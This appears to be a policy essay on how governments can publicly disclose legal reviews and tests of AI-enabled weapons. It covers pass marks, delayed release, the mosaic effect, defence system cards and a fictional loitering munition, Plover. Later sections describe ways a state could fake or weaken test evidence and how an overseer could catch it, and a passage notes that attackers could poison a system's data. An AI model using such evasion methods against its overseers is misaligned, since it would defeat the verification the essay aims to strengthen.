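| Changes since approval | Review took place; conclusion obeyed | Which countermeasures led to an update | Totals on fixed dates |
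| Incidents | Adequate test record; conclusion obeyed | What confused the weapon | Number by severity; causes for cleared readers |

### The review and the people who carried it out

If a company already sells a weapon at arms fairs, a rival state gains very little from learning when the weapon was legally reviewed. Dates are more sensitive for secret weapons. The Pentagon can restrict information about some secret programmes to four people on each congressional defence or intelligence committee. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests ending this practice for AI-derived weapons to reassure rivals. It also warns that such changes could reveal to rivals that new AI weapons are coming, and might help provoke a preventive war.

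*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes notifying legislatures that an internal review took place and what it concluded about proportionality, without disclosing the evidence. The proposal covers offensive operations that could harm civilians. Its main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the duty begins only when the government makes a particular internal finding, so a government can avoid notification by never making that finding. Parliament could avoid this problem by refusing to fund any weapon unless its papers include a review number or a signed explanation of why it didn't need a review.

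Reviewers' qualifications are worth publishing because, as CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) notes, judging whether an AI system works as intended takes specialist knowledge. Even a careless ministry employs qualified lawyers, but it is less likely to have had a machine-learning engineer examine the tests. Ministries should also disclose who decides the reviewers' promotions. They can withhold the reviewers' names, since publishing them would mainly help foreign intelligence services.

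A state can publish its list of legal questions and reveal little that is secret, because the law is already public. If the list for a weapon that attacks people doesn't mention surrendering soldiers, a humanitarian lawyer can ask why. But a complete list is weak evidence that the review was thorough, since a state can copy it from the ICRC's guide.

Dissent is harder to publish. An enemy who learned that one reviewer objected to the weapon's performance at night would know when to move, and reviewers might stop writing objections down if they expected them to be published. A yearly total avoids both problems. For example, a ministry could report that reviewers dissented in four of 50 reviews, three times about testing and once about the law. A total of zero could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object.

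### Why the number of trials is safer than the failure conditions

Suppose a weapon destroys 90% of the uncovered trucks it attacks but only 30% of those under wet camouflage netting. An enemy that covers a tenth of its trucks with wet netting will lose 84% of those attacked. If the ministry publishes the weakness, the enemy can cover every truck and cut its losses to 30%.

A ministry can usually disclose the total number of trials safely. If it publishes only that it ran 4,000, the enemy learns that the programme was fairly serious and perhaps expensive, but not how to hide a truck from the weapon. A very low total, however, could show that the weapon is still experimental, and monthly figures could reveal when it will be ready. Live trials of a weapon that destroys itself also use up stock, so a range such as "300 to 500" is safer than an exact number.

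Publishing failure conditions can endanger civilians too. If the software mistakes tractors for rocket launchers at dusk, an enemy could send farmers out then to provoke an attack on them and film it. But the farmers would also want to know about the fault. The ministry should fix it or ban the weapon's use at dusk, and someone outside the ministry should confirm that it has. If the ministry can do neither, it shouldn't field the weapon, whether or not it publishes the fault.

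Error rates are easier to handle because outsiders mostly want to know how often the weapon attacks civilians, while an enemy mostly wants to know how often it misses soldiers. A ministry can therefore publish evidence about wrongful attacks and keep the rate of missed targets secret.

Evaluators also shouldn't disclose how wrongful attacks break down by type of vehicle. An enemy that learned the weapon almost never attacks ambulances might use them to carry ammunition, which would be illegal but might work.

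Evaluators can disclose part of the test method. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) reports that states worry about how much detail they would share about testing, and warns that too much openness could show attackers how to poison a system's data or interfere with its operation. A ministry could therefore publish how it chose its scenarios, who ran them and what counted as a failure, but keep the scenarios and the sources of its training images secret.

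### Pass marks, delays and totals

A pass mark lets a ministry disclose a limit without the exact result. For example, it might decide before testing that a weapon may make at most three wrongful attacks in 4,000 simulated encounters with civilians. A pass then gives 95% confidence that the true rate in encounters like those simulated is below one in 500, subject to the usual limits of test results. Readers don't learn how many wrongful attacks the weapon made, but they can debate whether one in 500 is acceptable, which is a reasonable question for a parliament.

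The ministry should publish the number of attempts too, since repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

Delayed release suits facts that lose their military value over time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a level of disclosure that requires researchers to register what they are withholding and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. A ministry could do the same with the conditions under which a system fails.

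The ministry could release the failure conditions once the weapon has left service and tests show that its successors don't share the fault. This is better than releasing them after a fixed number of years, because a new weapon trained on the same images may inherit its predecessor's faults. To avoid indefinite delay, the ministry should also set a final date, after which it would need an overseer's permission to keep the file closed.

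A ministry could also publish totals across its weapons, as the British AI Security Institute did for commercial models it didn't name. Readers could then see that a problem is common without learning which weapons have it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) already gives a department-wide summary of the work of the senior officers responsible for AI. The same kind of report could include a table of test failures, though that would be a much bigger step.

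### Limits, updates and incidents

Some limits on use are safer to publish than others. Publishing "never attack people on foot" helps outsiders check compliance, because a video could show a breach. It also gives enemy soldiers a reason to leave their vehicles when they hear the weapon overhead, though many would do that anyway. An enemy could exploit "never use in towns", which sounds equally humane, by parking its artillery beside blocks of flats. Publishing "never use in fog" would reveal when to attack. Cleared overseers should see all three limits, but the first is the best one to publish.

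The timing of update announcements can also reveal sensitive information. If a ministry announces a new software version a week after an enemy starts using a new kind of camouflage, the enemy will guess that the camouflage worked. Reporting updates every six months would hide the connection. The report could give the number of updates, how many the lawyers reviewed again, and how many the ministry judged too minor for a new review.

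Keeping such records costs money. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of an American defence toolkit, asks buyers whether they and the supplier have budgeted for updating a system's documentation and for monitoring and retraining the system.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) discusses states sharing information about incidents involving large, adaptable AI models. Participants in the workshop behind the paper couldn't settle what should count as an incident, or why anyone would report one accurately. A ministry reporting on its own weapons can at least set the definition in advance. Otherwise it might relabel an embarrassing strike as a "technical irregularity" and leave it out of the total. The definition could include every attack on something other than the intended target, and every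 case in which an operator stopped such an attack.

The victims of an attack already know it happened, so refusing to acknowledge it protects very little. The cause is more sensitive, because an enemy could try to reproduce it.

### How harmless facts combine

The mosaic effect can arise from very ordinary facts. Suppose a ministry's standard list contains six conditions: daylight, darkness, dust, heat haze, built-up areas and snow. Three sources then publish one fact each:

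| Source | Published fact |
|---|---|
| Ministry | Live trials covered five of the six conditions |
| Manufacturer | All live trials took place at a desert range in July |
| Local newspaper | A mountain brigade will receive the weapon this autumn |

The first two facts together show that nobody tested the weapon in snow. An enemy who also learns the third knows which brigade may have trouble with it and in which season. No official released a secret, and all three facts might have passed a check that considered each one separately, such as the Dutch ministry's check for earlier disclosures.

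Totals can reveal a single system's results in a similar way. If a ministry reports 14 wrongful attacks in tests of ten systems, then adds one system and reports 23, anyone can work out that the new system made nine, provided the other figures haven't changed. Adding several systems at once would be safer.

No rule can catch every combination of disclosures that would reveal a weakness, but one office should keep a list of everything already public about each weapon, including what the manufacturer and the troops have posted. Before each release, somebody who hasn't read the secret file should try to work out the weapon's weaknesses from that list and the new document. This person should be allowed to search the internet, since the enemy will. A fixed form also helps because a ministry can assess all its answers together before publishing any, which it can't do if it answers journalists'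 questions one at a time.

### System cards for defence

AI companies already use a fixed form of this kind, called a system card. Shoker and colleagues describe it as a document that sets out a system's intended uses, limitations and the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Readers don't need access to the model, so a card can describe what the system does without revealing the research needed to copy it.

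For defence systems, Shoker and colleagues would add the risks that arise when people work with the system, including relying on it too much. This information could help outsiders interpret an accident. Their example is a 2021 UN report that described the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone as a lethal autonomous weapon used in Libya. The description caused considerable controversy, partly because outsiders can't easily tell what a machine did and what its operators did.

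CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a system card template for UK national security bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. The template has fields for legal, supply-chain, performance, security and ethical matters, and is meant to help suppliers and buyers share information. CETaS found that government bodies often understand the technology less well than industry does, and that suppliers need stronger incentives to be open. A reviewing lawyer could use such a card as an index to the evidence, but the supplier would have filled in much of the card.

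*Defence AI assurance* (Knack et al., 2025), cited in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), proposes a template specifically for defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* also mentions sets of assurance questions and a template model card, a similar document about a single AI model, which the ministry had made available internally. Publishing the blank forms would let outsiders see whether they include questions about failed trials, without revealing anything about any weapon.

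The card should describe the weapon in the terms Lundgren and Wood recommend: how autonomous it is, in which functions, and whether its designers meant it to attack people or objects. This is better than a label such as "autonomous", which governments define differently. A British definition from 2017 covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so Britain could say it had no fully autonomous weapons even if it had weapons that most other governments would call autonomous. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served a political aim.

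A ministry also has to keep its secret and public cards consistent. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes a program that fills in a template from a central record and can produce both internal and public cards. An overseer could rerun such a program to check that the public card leaves out only the fields the ministry is allowed to withhold.

### A fictional loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a country buys one called Plover. Its disclosure could have three layers, starting with a one-page public statement:

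> **Plover: public statement on legal review 14**
>
> Plover was approved with software version 3 on 8 June, before purchase. It finds, tracks and attacks military vehicles within an area and time set by an operator, who can cancel an attack but does not approve each one. The software does not learn in service. Two military lawyers and a machine-learning engineer carried out the review, and none of them reports to the team buying Plover. The full list of legal questions they considered is attached. Plover was tested in 4,000 simulated encounters with civilians and 300 to 500 live flights. An independent team chose the scenarios and did not show them to the developer. The pass mark, set beforehand, was at most three wrongful attacks in the simulations. Version 2 failed, and version 3 passed on new scenarios. Plover must not attack people on foot, and its other limits are secret. The overseer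 states: "We have read the whole file. The secret limits exclude the conditions in which wrongful attacks occurred." The next report on updates and incidents is due on 1 January.

The overseers' file contains the legal opinion, any dissent, every limit, and the error rates for each condition. It records that version 2 made nine wrongful attacks, seven of them on tractors in heavy dust. After the developer retrained the software, version 3 made two, both on tractors in dust. The reviewers therefore banned Plover's use in dust. Allies that fight beside Plover would need to know about the ban, and an ally buying it would also need most of the performance data. Neither would need the reviewers' names or the notes of their internal arguments.

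The sealed record holds the exact software, all 8,000 simulated encounters from both tests, and the video and radar recordings from the flights. The ministry publishes a cryptographic commitment to the record on the day of approval, so later changes would be detectable. After civilian deaths, a judge could order the ministry to open part of the record, and the rest would become public under the delayed-release rule.

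Suppose Plover later kills a farmer on a tractor during a dust storm. The public can't tell that the unit broke a limit, because the limit is secret, but the overseer could announce that the unit had breached a condition of the review without saying which one. If the ministry claimed that the air was clear, the overseer could check the claim against Plover's recording of the attack.

### Whether the public statement is too bland to persuade

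Critics could reasonably object that the most persuasive facts about Plover are still secret. Israel has denied that it uses AI to select targets without human involvement, but Marijan reports that the denial did not satisfy people alarmed by accounts of Israeli targeting systems in Gaza. Marijan also thinks an extensive outside audit of military AI is unlikely, so many states might publish the first page and never let an overseer in.

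Plover's statement is more useful than a simple denial because it contains details that others could prove wrong. A former engineer could reveal that the developer saw the scenarios, or a video could show Plover attacking someone on foot. The ministry also admits that version 2 failed, which a careless state would rather leave out.

Even so, the statement is fairly weak evidence on its own. Suppose 90 of 100 careful states would publish a statement this specific, and so would 60 of 100 careless ones. An outsider who started with even odds would be 60% confident that a state publishing one was careful. Now suppose an independent overseer checks the statements and confirms 81 of the 90 from careful states but only 12 of the 60 from careless ones. The same outsider could be about 87% confident in a state whose statement was confirmed.

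The objection holds for a public statement that nobody checks. To remedy this, the ministry has to let someone credible read about the dust problem and say publicly whether the statement is fair. It doesn't have to publish the problem itself.

### Whether a state could fake it

A state could also invent the whole statement. Shoker and colleagues warn that outsiders can struggle to verify system cards, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their systems can do. They recommend supporting the cards with other measures, such as joint red teaming.

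One dishonest official could fake the public statement. The overseers' file is harder to fake because its contents must agree with one another. If the ministry hid some of version 3's wrongful attacks, the overseers could find them by rerunning the 4,000 simulations on the sealed software, provided the ministry had sealed the real software and scenarios.

The overseer can check live flights, which nobody can rerun, by comparing a random sample of flight logs with the test range's own radar recordings. If the ministry had falsified 12 of 400 logs, an overseer who checked 100 and could recognise any false log among them would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

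The ministry could falsify the radar recordings too, but it would need help from the range staff and would have to do it before committing to the record. It would also have to alter the recording for every false log, because it couldn't know which flights the overseer would choose. A determined state might manage this, though each extra person involved could later reveal it.

A simpler way to cheat is to make the tests too easy. If the simulated tractors never towed trailers, Plover could pass without anyone falsifying a log, and the sealed record would be an accurate record of a bad test. The overseer should therefore add some scenarios of its own. If Plover made only two wrongful attacks in the ministry's 4,000 scenarios but ten in the overseer's 200, the overseer would have good reason to distrust the ministry's test, even if its own scenarios were deliberately harder.

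A rival may suspect that the overseers are helping the ministry deceive it. In that case, the ministry could offer to run a yes-or-no test of Plover's sealed software jointly with the rival, without opening the overseers' file.
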